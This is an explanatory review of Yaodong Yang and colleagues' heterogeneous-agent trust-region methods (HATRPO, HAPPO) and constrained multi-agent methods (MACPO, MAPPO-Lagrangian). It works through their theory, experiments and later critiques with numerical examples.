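# Yaodong Yang's work on heterogeneous-agent and constrained multi-agent policy optimisation

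## Training teams of agents before 2021

Yaodong Yang works at the Institute for AI at Peking University. Between 2021 and 2024, Yang and various co-authors published methods for training teams of agents by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn rewards. Most of this work appears in three papers. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced the algorithms HATRPO and HAPPO. It was released in September 2021 and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. Its joint first authors are Jakub Grudzien Kuba, then at Oxford and Huawei, and Ruiqing Chen of ShanghaiTech University.

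*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), a preprint by Gu, Kuba and colleagues, followed a month later and added safety constraints. Shangding Gu of the Technical University of Munich and Kuba are joint first authors. A related journal article with a partly different author list, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (2023), by Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*. The last of the three main papers, *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, turned the first pair of algorithms into a general framework and was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Yifan Zhong, Kuba and Xidong Feng contributed equally to it. Yang is the corresponding author of all three main papers, and Kuba is the only person listed among the first authors of all three.

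All of this extends ideas that other people had worked out for a single agent.

### The game and its vocabulary

Multi-Agent MuJoCo, one of the test suites in the 2021 paper, divides simulated bodies into separate agents. In a four-legged robot, for example, each leg can be an agent. Kuba and colleagues describe such a problem as a cooperative Markov game. It consists of a set of n agents, a set of states (the positions and speeds of the robot's parts), a set of actions for each agent (the torques at its joints), a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The game is cooperative because all the agents share one reward. If the robot moves forward, every leg receives the same reward, whatever that leg contributed.

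A leg's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. The joint policy is the product of the legs' policies, so in any given state each leg draws its action independently of the others. The return, written J, is the expected sum of discounted future rewards:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

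The advantage A(s, a) is the team's expected return from taking joint action a in state s and then following its current policy, minus its expected return from following that policy from the start. A positive advantage means that the action has a higher expected return than the current policy averages in that state.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q over actions, it is the sum of p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions, which is zero when the distributions match. If a leg's policy changes from pushing off 50% of the time to 60%, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 0.02.

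A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise J by changing its own policy alone. In a cooperative game this is a fairly weak property. Suppose the reward for two legs is 2 when both trot, 1 when both pace, and 0 when they differ. Both pacing is a Nash equilibrium, because the reward would fall to 0 if either leg switched alone, but it gives only half the best possible reward.

### Trust regions for one agent

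In the simplest case, a single agent controls the whole robot. It gathers data with its current policy and uses that data to try to pick a better one. But a new policy leads the robot into different states, where the old data may be thin or missing, so a change that looks good on the old data can make the robot fall over.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced TRPO, put a limit on how wrong the old data can be:

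J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · maxKL(old, new), where C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²

L(new) is the surrogate return, which can be estimated from the old data. It is the old policy's return plus the advantages of the actions the new policy would choose, added up as if the robot still visited each state as often as it did under the old policy. The term maxKL is the KL divergence between the two policies in the state where they differ most, and C is the penalty per unit of that divergence. C grows with max|A|, the largest advantage (positive or negative) of any action in any state, because that limits how much changing one action can matter. C also grows steeply as γ approaches 1, because later rewards then count for more and a detour into unfamiliar states can keep reducing the return for longer.

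One of the proofs helps explain why small changes are safe. If the two policies pick the same action with probability 1 − α in every state, the surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement and goes wrong only from the second one on. The error is therefore of order α², which shrinks much faster than the change itself.

Monotonic improvement now takes three lines. Call the right-hand side of the bound M(new).

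- At the old policy the KL term is zero and the surrogate equals the true return, so M(old) = J(old).
- If the agent picks the policy that maximises M, then M(new) is at least M(old), because keeping the old policy was one of the options.
- The bound gives J(new) ≥ M(new). Hence J(new) ≥ J(old).

So the return never falls from one round to the next if the agent's advantage estimates are exact and it maximises M.

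C can be so large that maximising M barely changes the policy. For γ = 0.99, the formula gives 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or 39,600 times the largest advantage. Suppose an agent has two actions, with advantages of +1 and −1 in every state, and starts by choosing each half the time. Suppose also that its actions don't affect which states come next. Maximising M then raises the probability of the good action from 50% to about 50.13%. The surrogate is exactly right in this example, so the agent could safely jump to 100% at once, but the bound has to cover the worst case. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) quotes a tighter form of the inequality behind the KL term, which would halve C, but the agent would still move only to 50.25%.

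To avoid this problem, Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence in the version they ran. They limited the average divergence over visited states, because limiting the maximum over all states would have required a separate constraint for each one. They also estimated advantages from samples, while the proof assumes exact values. With δ = 0.01, which they used in all experiments, the agent in the example could go from 50% to about 57% in one update, more than fifty times as far as the penalty allows.

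The proof does not cover any of these changes, but experiments support them reasonably well. In simulated locomotion, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, while the closest older method, which used a fixed penalty, never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. Testing the maximum-KL limit was feasible only on a small pole-balancing problem, where it behaved much like the average-KL limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that a step under an average-KL limit can reduce the return by no more than a bound that depends on δ, which is considerably weaker than a guarantee that the return won't fall. Replacing the maximum with an average is still standard. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, starts from the 2015 bound and replaces the worst-case maximum with a batch average to make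 it tractable.

TRPO is also laborious to compute, since each update needs second derivatives of the KL divergence. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, offered a cheaper substitute, PPO. For each sampled action it takes the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, usually 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had probability 0.5 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.6. The minimum matters when r has moved in the wrong direction. If a good action's ratio has fallen to 0.7, clipping alone would fix the term at 0.8·A, leaving no gradient to raise the ratio back towards 1. The minimum preserves that gradient by using the unclipped value, 0.7·A.

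Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty reached 0.74, and the version with no limit at all scored −0.39, worse than random. But clipping removes the reward for going too far without preventing it. Once a sample is clipped it exerts no force, and updates driven by other samples can carry the policy further out. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the point bluntly: the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, and a policy can step arbitrarily far past the clipping range. (The paper adds that clipping has a different theoretical justification, from later work by Kuba and others.)

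### From one agent to a team

A single PPO agent can control the whole robot, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents it replaces, and the controller needs every part's sensor readings in one place. At the other extreme, each agent can learn alone and treat its teammates as part of the environment, but that environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too.

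The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that training mostly happens in a laboratory or a simulator, where agents can access each other's observations and the full state. This extra information mainly helps the critic, a second neural network that estimates expected returns and so supplies the advantages. The critic is used only in training, and during execution each agent acts on its own observations.

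Researchers extended PPO to teams of agents in two versions that differ in the critic's input. In IPPO (independent PPO), which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested, the critic receives only the agent's own observations. In MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), it also receives global information. On a hard StarCraft map called *corridor*, IPPO won 80% of its games and an early version of MAPPO won none. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) then tuned both methods carefully in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, and on the same map MAPPO won 100% and IPPO 98.4%. The earlier gap therefore probably had more to do with settings and inputs than with centralisation itself. The global critic did help in the card game Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and IPPO 20.75, while with two players they scored about the same.

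Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO performed worse when it reused each batch of data too many times, and they recommended keeping the clipping parameter ε below 0.2. They guessed that limiting reuse and clipping both restrict how much each agent's policy changes while its teammates are adapting to it. Schroeder de Witt's group suspected that clipping was essential to IPPO for a similar reason, but neither group had a proof.

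### One network for everyone

Both methods usually ran with parameter sharing, in which all agents used the same neural network as their policy. This was appealing because every agent's experience trains that network, and a larger team needs no extra networks. Yu's group reported that sharing made learning more efficient.

Kuba and colleagues criticised the practice with a small example. An even number n of agents act in an environment with a single state, and each picks 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all pick 0 and the second half all pick 1, or the reverse, and earns 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can easily earn 1, because the first half can always pick 0 and the second half can always pick 1.

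Agents that share a policy all see the same state, so they all pick 0 with the same probability θ. Each winning pattern needs n/2 zeros and n/2 ones in fixed places, which gives an expected reward of

2 · θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2)

This is largest at θ = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. The agents can do no better than toss fair coins, and only two of the 2ⁿ possible patterns win. Two agents get half the achievable reward, four get an eighth, and ten get 1/512, or about 0.2%. In their 2022 ICLR slides, Kuba, Chen and colleagues list this ratio first among the shortcomings of earlier approaches.

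The arithmetic is right, but the example only works if the agents can't tell themselves apart. The usual fix is to add each agent's identity to its input. A single network can then represent the rule "pick 0 if your number is at most n/2, otherwise pick 1", which removes the whole loss. In StarCraft, the local observations that Yu's agents received already included an agent ID. The 2/2ⁿ result shows that sharing one network can be disastrous in principle, but it is weak evidence of how much MAPPO was losing on the benchmarks of the time.

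Zhong and colleagues accept the reply but list its limits. They cite earlier work and their own experiments as evidence that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with one another when they train the same weights. Sharing only among similar agents helps in some cases, but requires knowing beforehand which agents are similar. A shared network also needs inputs and outputs of the same shape for every agent, and a robot's arm and leg may have different sensors and different numbers of joints. Engineers can pad the shorter vectors with dummy entries, but Zhong's group considers this neither elegant nor general.

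This last objection seems the strongest for robotics, where the agents can be unlike parts of one robot that apply continuous torques. The MAPPO study had not tested such a case. Yu's group acknowledged that all their benchmarks used discrete actions and nearly all had interchangeable agents. They shared parameters only among agents with identical observation and action spaces, and trained separate networks in the one task where these differed.

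MAPPO can also run without parameter sharing, as Kuba and colleagues acknowledge. Each agent then has its own network and its own trust region, and the agents can still converge on identical behaviour if that is best. But each agent now evaluates its update as if its teammates' policies stayed fixed, and updates that would each raise the return alone can lower it when made together.

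## Updating agents one at a time with HATRPO and HAPPO, 2021

Zhong and colleagues use a small game to show how joint updates go wrong. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 2 if they choose differently, and −1 if both choose 1.

Suppose each agent chooses 0 with probability 0.7. They choose differently 42% of the time and both choose 1 in 9% of cases, so the expected return is 0.42 × 2 − 0.09 = 0.75. If its teammate keeps this policy, an agent can expect 0.6 from choosing 0 and 1.1 from choosing 1. This is true for both agents, so if they update at the same time, both switch to 1 and the team gets −1, the worst result in the game.

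If they update in turn, the first agent switches to 1 and the return rises to 1.1. The second agent now has a teammate that always chooses 1, so it would get 2 from choosing 0 and −1 from choosing 1. It picks 0, and the team earns 2, the best result in the game.

### Dividing up the team's advantage

HATRPO and HAPPO extend this turn-taking to games with many agents and many states. This requires a way to score one agent's action given what the agents before it have done.

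Put the agents in any order. Let Q_m be the team's expected return from a given state when the first m agents take specified actions and the rest draw theirs from their current policies. Q₀ specifies nobody's action, so it is the ordinary expected return from that state, while Q_n specifies everybody's. Agent m's advantage, given the actions of the agents before it, is

A_m = Q_m − Q_(m−1)

The multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma says that these add up to the joint advantage:

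A(s, a) = A₁ + A₂ + … + A_n

The proof is to write the sum out as (Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Q_n − Q_(n−1)). Everything cancels except Q_n − Q₀, which is the joint advantage by definition.

In the two-agent game, Q₀ is 0.75. When the first agent chooses 1, Q₁ is 1.1, so A₁ = 0.35. If the second agent then chooses 0, A₂ = 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, and the total is 1.25, which equals the rise from 0.75 to 2. If it also chooses 1, A₂ = −1 − 1.1 = −2.1, and the total is −1.75. When the agents update at the same time, each agent's advantage for choosing 1 is calculated as 0.35, but once the first agent has chosen 1, the second agent's advantage for the same choice is −2.1.

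The lemma holds in every cooperative game. Kuba and colleagues contrast it with methods such as QMIX, which must assume that the team's value splits into separate values for each agent in a particular way. However, the lemma only divides a total among the agents, and the credit each agent gets depends on the order. If the agent choosing 0 goes first, it gets −0.15 and its partner gets 1.4, again totalling 1.25.

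### From the lemma to a guarantee

The TRPO bound already applies to a team if one treats the joint policy as a single large policy. Kuba and colleagues split both parts of it by agent. By the lemma, the surrogate gain becomes a sum of terms L_m. Each L_m is the average of A_m when the agents before m follow their new policies and agent m follows its candidate policy, in the states the old team visited. The agents draw their actions independently, so the joint KL divergence in any state is the sum of the agents' own divergences. The maximum of a sum can't exceed the sum of the maxima, which gives

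J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σ [ L_m − C · maxKL_m ]

Here C is the same constant as in TRPO, computed from the joint advantages.

The bracket for agent m depends only on the new policies of agents 1 to m, so later agents cannot spoil it. It is also zero if agent m keeps its old policy, whatever the agents before it did, because A_m compares the agent's action with its own old average. The procedure follows directly:

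1. Compute the joint advantage of every joint action in every state, and from these C.
2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. Let each agent in turn choose the policy that maximises its bracket, given the new policies already chosen.

Each agent can make its bracket zero by keeping its policy unchanged, so every maximised bracket is at least zero. Their sum is therefore also at least zero, and J(new) ≥ J(old). The two-agent game ends after the first move, so γ = 0 and C = 0, and the two brackets are 0.35 and 0.9.

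Kuba and colleagues also prove that the procedure leads towards Nash equilibria, provided that every update order has a fixed, positive probability and every policy keeps some minimum probability on each action. Rewards are bounded, so the return cannot rise forever and the gain per round shrinks to zero, including the gain from whichever agent goes first. Only the first agent compares its options against teammates who have not yet changed in that round, which is the comparison that defines a Nash equilibrium. A fixed order would limit this argument to one agent, but the random order puts every agent first again and again, so in the limit none of them has a profitable change left.

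The equilibrium may be poor, as with the two pacing legs. If both agents in the game choose 0 with probability exactly 0.6, each has an expected reward of 0.8 whichever action it takes, so the team can stay at 0.8 even though a reward of 2 is possible.

### How HATRPO and HAPPO run

HATRPO replaces the exact procedure with steps that work for neural networks:

1. The team acts with its current policies and stores what happens. One central critic supplies an estimated joint advantage for each stored step.
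2. The program draws a random order and gives each stored step a weight M, which starts out as that step's advantage.
3. The first agent computes the gradient g of its objective, the direction in its parameters that favours actions with high M.
4. It turns g into the natural gradient H⁻¹g, where H holds the second derivatives of the average KL divergence. This shortens the step in directions that change the policy a lot. Multiplying by √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) then takes the agent roughly as far as an average-KL limit of δ allows.
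5. A line search tries that step, then shorter ones, until the objective improves enough on the stored data.
6. The agent multiplies M at every stored step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one for the action it took there. The next agent repeats steps 3 to 6.

After the last turn, the program retrains the critic and the team collects new data.

The multiplication in step 6 adjusts later agents' updates for the changes already made to earlier agents. In the two-agent game, the stored data come from a team whose first agent chose 1 only 30% of the time. It now always chooses 1, so steps where it did so count 3.3 times as much and the others count for nothing. For the second agent, the remaining data give a joint advantage of 1.25 for choosing 0 and −1.75 for choosing 1. Its own advantages are 0.9 and −2.1, each lower by 0.35, so the difference between the two actions is the same.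 HATRPO therefore needs only one critic for the whole team, whereas the older method MADDPG trains one for each agent.

HAPPO keeps the loop but replaces steps 3 to 5 with PPO's clipped objective, using M in place of the advantage. It clips only the current agent's probability ratio. M includes the product of the earlier agents' ratios, and HAPPO puts no limit on that product.

The KL limit and the turn-taking do different jobs, as the two-agent game shows. Suppose both agents update at once, with exact advantages and a limit of δ = 0.01. The crash to −1 disappears, because each agent can lower its 0.7 only to about 0.63, and the return rises to 0.79. But they keep making identical moves and end up hovering around 0.6, the poor equilibrium. If they take turns under the same limit, they separate in the second round. The first agent goes down to about 0.56, the second then does better by choosing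 0 more often, and from there they head towards 2. (In real training, sampling noise would probably separate them too.)

Simultaneous updates can still lower the return when the limit is loose. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, two agents draw numbers from bell curves centred on −0.25 and 0.25, and the reward is the product of the numbers. With δ = 0.5, each agent can shift its centre by up to 1. The expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56 if both take full steps at once, but rises to 0.94 if they take them in turn. However, this δ is fifty times the 0.01 used in the original TRPO experiments, and at 0.01 simultaneous steps would raise the expected reward slightly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the failure depends on a large learning rate.

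### What the proof assumes

| | Proof | Running code |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages | Exact, for every state and joint action | Estimates from a batch of data and a learned critic |
| Each agent's update | The exact maximiser of its bracket | One approximate step (HATRPO) or several passes of gradient ascent (HAPPO) |
| Limit on change | A penalty of C times the largest KL divergence in any state | An average-KL limit (HATRPO) or clipping (HAPPO) |
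| What agents observe | The full state | Often only their own observations, sometimes with a memory of earlier ones |

These differences matter because the proof relies on each agent correctly determining when its bracket is positive. With noisy advantage estimates, an agent can raise its estimated score while lowering the true return. On the last row, Zhong and colleagues explain that they assume full observation to keep the theory manageable, since solving team problems with partial observations can take super-exponential time in the worst case.

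The description of HATRPO and HAPPO as "tractable approximations" of the procedure seems right. The 2021 paper claims monotonic improvement for the two algorithms themselves in its abstract, but its theorem doesn't prove that. Zhong's group later tried to narrow this gap between the theory and the algorithms with a more general framework.

### The 2021 experiments

Kuba and colleagues first compared their algorithms with MAPPO on three StarCraft maps, two rated hard and one super-hard. Every method reached a 100% win rate. They concluded that the benchmark was too easy to show differences between the methods, and that sharing one network among the agents was sufficient for it.

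HATRPO and HAPPO beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on all the Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, which ranged from an ant divided between two agents to a humanoid divided among 17, one per joint. The gap grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost every task, and Kuba's group thought this was because HATRPO's explicit KL limit is closer to the theory.

It is harder to tell how much of the lead came from updating agents one at a time. In the main comparison, IPPO and MAPPO shared parameters among agents, while HATRPO and HAPPO did not. HATRPO still beat both older methods in an extra test without parameter sharing, so sharing can't fully explain the lead. But HATRPO also uses natural gradients, which the older methods do not, and its KL limit varied by task, between 0.0001 and 0.001, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO used one learning rate and one clipping range across tasks. HAPPO would have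 been a better choice for the extra test because it differs from MAPPO without parameter sharing mainly in the order of updates and the weight M.

Kuba's group also tested two altered versions of HATRPO, one with a fixed update order and one with shared parameters, on a two-agent task and a six-agent task. Both versions did worse than the original, by a larger margin with six agents, but still beat MAPPO.

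### Progress lost within a round

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters*, looked at what happens between one agent's turn and the next. By the time agent i updates, the agents before it have changed, but the advantages still describe the old team. For a simple sequential method, they show that the resulting error bound contains the term

2 · max|A| · (α₁ + … + α_(i−1)) / (1 − γ)

where α_j is the most probability that agent j has moved between actions in any state. With γ = 0.99, each earlier agent that moves one percentage point adds twice the largest advantage to the possible error. Agent i can't reduce this by taking a smaller step. Wang's group finds similar terms for HAPPO, so a single agent's turn has no guarantee of improving the return.

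This problem doesn't arise in the two-agent game, because the game ends after one move. In a longer task, the old advantages are calculated as if every agent goes back to its old policy from the next step on. If the agent controlling a robot's front leg has just learned a longer stride, the agent controlling the back leg still evaluates its actions as if the robot will continue with the short one.

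Wang and colleagues accept that the guarantee for a whole round still holds. The team bound also applies to a partly updated team, since agents that haven't had their turn contribute zero. So in the exact procedure, every partly updated team is at least as good as the old one. If the first agent raises the return from 10 to 12, the second might bring it back to 11 but not below 10. The criticism is therefore that later updates can undo gains made earlier in the round, though the team never acts with the partly updated policies.

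Their algorithm, A2PO, re-estimates the advantages before each agent's turn to approximate those of the partly updated team. It gives later steps in the stored data less weight when the updated agents would be less likely to take the same actions. This restores a guarantee for each turn, but only if the corrected advantages are accurate, because the bound includes their remaining error divided by 1 − γ. A2PO also prioritises agents with large expected advantages in every other turn, and clips the updates of earlier agents more tightly.

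A2PO clearly performed best in the tests, though some of them put HAPPO at a disadvantage. Across nine StarCraft maps, A2PO averaged 96.9%, MAPPO 88.7% and HAPPO 81.9%. All the methods shared parameters there, so each HAPPO update also changed the policies of agents that had already been updated. The football results are fairer because every agent had its own network. In five-a-side games, A2PO scored 9.0 goals on average, HAPPO 2.7 and MAPPO 2.0. CoPPO, which updates agents simultaneously but allows for their teammates' changes, scored 4.4, so updating agents one at a time was not enough to put HAPPO ahead. Adding only the advantage correction to HAPPO improved it significantly, which is the most direct evidence for the criticism.

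Updating agents one at a time also takes longer, since each agent has to wait for the ones before it. Wang's group updated agents in blocks on the larger tasks to keep training times comparable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues developed this idea in *B2MAPO* (2024) by grouping agents that seem independent of one another and updating each group at once. They report 60.4% less training time than A2PO.

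### Noise from multiplied ratios

HAPPO's weight M can also let a few stored steps dominate the last agent's update. If 16 agents each raise the probability of their action at one step by 20%, which is within the usual clipping range, the seventeenth agent's advantage for that step is multiplied by 1.2¹⁶, or about 18. If they all lower it by 20%, the factor is about 0.03.

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) shows that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated. All the agents use the same advantage estimates, so they tend to favour the actions in the same stored steps, and their ratios rise together. In HAPPO runs on the 17-agent humanoid, the variance of the weighted advantages peaked at over a million. With six or eight agents, it peaked at between about 10 and 100.

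To fix this, they cap the product of the earlier agents' ratios at 1. The variance then can't exceed the square of the largest advantage, however large the team. This introduces bias, because actions that teammates now take more often no longer gain weight. In the two-agent game, the second agent would still make the right choice, because the cap shrinks its two scores to 0.375 and −0.525 but keeps them in the same order.

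Le and Ta also prove a convergence rate, which the 2021 theorem lacked. After K rounds, the gap to a Nash equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof again assumes exact advantages, although the method is designed for noisy ones. Le and Ta leave a sample-based analysis to future work, and say it is still unknown whether trust-region methods with independently acting agents can reach the best joint policy.

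They tested capped versions of both algorithms against the originals and MAPPO, with separate networks and at least three random seeds per task. Capped HATRPO beat the original on all nine MuJoCo tasks and all three super-hard StarCraft maps. Capped HAPPO came first on two of those maps, while MAPPO was slightly better on the third, which has 27 agents. The differences were negligible on three simpler tasks with at most three agents, as expected if the problem comes from multiplying many ratios.

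The evidence that lower variance explains the gains is less clear. Running fewer parallel simulations makes the estimates noisier. Capped HAPPO beat the original on five of six tasks with half the usual number of simulations, and on four with a quarter. Le and Ta acknowledge that high variance doesn't always destabilise training and may sometimes help agents explore.

They also found little difference between fixed and random update orders on two MuJoCo tasks, with six and 17 agents. This seems to conflict with the 2021 result, although that test used HATRPO and this one used the two versions of HAPPO. The 2021 convergence proof needs the random order, but the order's practical value is unclear because each test covered only two tasks.

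## Adding safety constraints with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, from 2021

HATRPO and HAPPO maximise a single shared reward, so they train a robot to brush against a wall if that makes it run faster. Engineers can subtract a penalty for each contact from the reward, but they have to guess how large the penalty should be. Gu and colleagues instead set a limit on unsafe behaviour and trained the team to maximise reward within that limit.

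### A cost and a limit for each agent

They call the problem a constrained Markov game. It is a cooperative game in which each agent i also has a cost, which depends on the state and on its own action, and a limit on that cost. (An agent may have several costs with separate limits, but one is enough to explain the method.) In their tests, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot is in danger and 0 otherwise. The agents still share one reward, but every agent's expected discounted cost has to stay within its limit:

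Jc_i = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ limit_i

With γ = 0.99, a robot that is in danger at every step has a total cost of 100. The limit applies to the average cost, so a single run can exceed it by a wide margin. For example, a team that is safe in 99 runs out of 100 and in danger at every step of the other has an expected cost of 1, which meets a limit of 1.

An agent's action can't change its teammates' costs immediately, but it can change the next state and so affect their costs later. Gu's group gives the example of a car that runs a red light. Other cars may not be at risk of hitting pedestrians at that moment, but the resulting traffic can soon create hazards.

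### The safe procedure

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced in 2017, handles such limits for a single agent. Gu, Yang and colleagues describe it in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Like TRPO, CPO maximises the surrogate return under an average-KL limit. It also requires the current expected cost, plus a surrogate for the change in cost, to stay within the cost limit. The cost surrogate has the same form as the return surrogate, but uses cost advantages instead of reward advantages.

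For a team, Gu and colleagues state the following bound on each agent's cost:

Jc_i(new) ≤ Jc_i(old) + Lc_i + C_i · Σ maxKL_m

Lc_i is the surrogate change in cost from agent i's own new policy. C_i is TRPO's constant C, computed from the agent's cost advantages instead of the reward advantages. The sum covers every agent, so a teammate's policy change can raise agent i's cost even if agent i keeps the same policy.

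The safe procedure keeps HATRPO's random order, and each agent still maximises the same bracket, but from a restricted set of policies. The new policy must keep the agent's own cost bound within its limit and be close enough to the old policy that no teammate's bound exceeds its limit. If the team was safe at the start of the round, keeping the old policy always meets both conditions, so each agent can still get a bracket of at least zero. The theorem is that the return never falls and every joint policy along the way meets every limit.

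### Problems with the safety theorem

The theorem is about a team that is safe throughout training, so it needs a safe starting policy. If an agent is already over its limit, the formula for how far its teammates may move gives a negative number, and no policy qualifies, not even the old one. Yet the pseudocode allows unsafe starting policies and refers readers to the experiments, which did begin with them. The experiments therefore test whether an unsafe team can learn to be safe, which the theorem does not cover.

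The permitted steps are also tiny. Suppose γ = 0.99, the largest cost advantage is 1, and an agent's expected cost is 1 below its limit. C_i is then 39,600, so the whole team shares a KL divergence limit of 1/39,600, or about 0.000025, per round. An agent that uses all of it can raise the probability of an action from 50% to about 50.4%.

If an agent is exactly at its limit, the budget is zero. Agents before it in the order can't change their policies, and agents after it can do so only if the agent at the limit first lowers its own cost. The best safe policy often puts an agent exactly at its limit, so the exact procedure could get stuck well before reaching that policy.

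A more basic problem with the bound is that Lc_i does not change when a teammate starts acting differently, because agent i's cost advantages are averages over its teammates' old behaviour. Suppose one robot can block a doorway, and a second robot incurs a cost of 1 at the next step if the doorway is blocked. The second robot's actions don't affect this cost, so its cost advantages are all zero. C_i is then zero too, and the bound implies that the second robot's expected cost can't rise. But if the first robot goes from blocking the doorway 50% of the time to 60%, the second robot's expected cost rises by about 0.1.

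The error comes from applying TRPO's inequality to the joint policy with the advantage of one agent's action, instead of the advantage of the joint action that the inequality requires. The safety half of the theorem is therefore false as stated. It looks repairable, because the decomposition lemma could divide each joint cost advantage among the agents, as it does for the reward. Each agent would then have to account for how its update affects every teammate's cost.

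### MACPO

MACPO adapts the procedure to neural networks. It uses the same loop as HATRPO, with an extra critic for each agent that estimates the agent's cost. On its turn, an agent does the following:

1. It computes g, the gradient of its reward objective, and b, the gradient of its cost surrogate. It also estimates e, its current expected cost minus its limit.
2. It looks for the parameter change x that maximises g·x, subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The first condition is a straight-line approximation of the cost limit. The second approximates the average-KL limit, with H as in HATRPO.
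3. The solution has the form x = H⁻¹(g − vb)/λ, where λ sets the length of the step. If the cost limit doesn't get in the way, v is zero and the agent takes an ordinary HATRPO step. Otherwise v is just large enough to keep the approximate cost within the limit.
4. A line search shortens the step until the reward objective improves and the estimated cost is within the limit on the stored data.
5. If this doesn't give an acceptable policy, the agent takes a recovery step along −H⁻¹b, which reduces its cost and ignores the reward.

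Suppose longer strides and higher steps would both earn a leg more reward, but longer strides would also take the robot closer to a wall. If the leg is already at its safety limit, v removes roughly the part of the update that lengthens the stride and keeps the part that lifts the foot. If the leg is over its safety limit and no step within the KL limit would bring it back, the recovery step moves it away from the wall, so MACPO can start from an unsafe policy.

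In the simulated-body tests, each agent's KL limit was 0.0065, about 260 times the whole team's budget in the example above. The problem with the bound also carries over to the algorithm. HATRPO's weight M adjusts each agent's reward objective for its teammates' updates, but MACPO makes no such adjustment to the cost. If two legs of one robot share a cost that is 1 below the limit, each can plan an update that uses the whole margin, and together they would end up about 1 over the limit.

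MACPO uses the same simplifications as the single-agent method CPO. Gu and colleagues note in their review that no analysis shows how far CPO's simplified problem can differ from the original one. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which describes MACPO among its baselines, cautions that MACPO's neural-network updates can break the constraints on individual runs because of sampling error, local approximations and a finite line search.

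### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian puts a price λ on cost. It replaces each agent's reward advantage with

A − λ · Ac

where Ac is the agent's cost advantage. An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5 scores 1.5 when λ is 1, but −0.5 when λ is 5. The price, known as a Lagrangian multiplier, rises while the agent's estimated cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never goes below zero. Despite its name, the algorithm updates agents one at a time with HAPPO's clipped objective and weight M. It needs no second derivatives, so it is cheaper to run than MACPO and easier to program.

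In their 2021 abstract, Gu and colleagues claim that both algorithms guarantee rising reward and satisfied constraints at every iteration. But MAPPO-Lagrangian has no step that rejects an update that breaks a limit, and it raises the penalty for violations only after a limit has been exceeded. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe their approach to safety as "soft". The 2022 review by Gu, Yang and others states that MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met.

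The released code may also adjust the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the safety penalty, very little. The 2021 paper lists a starting value of 0.78 and a learning rate of 0.001 for the multiplier, but Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the official code uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. If so, the multiplier depends mostly on its starting value, and the program comes close to subtracting a penalty with a fixed weight, which someone still has to guess.

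### Tests in simulation

Gu's group built two test suites because no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo adds walls and moving obstacles to the simulated robot tasks of Multi-Agent MuJoCo. In the ant tasks, the robot runs along a corridor about 9 or 10 metres wide, and the cost is 1 whenever it is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has toppled over. In the half-cheetah tasks, the danger is a moving bomb. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite uses robot arms, and in its peg-in-hole task two arms must fit a peg into a hole without bringing the peg too close to a marked zone.

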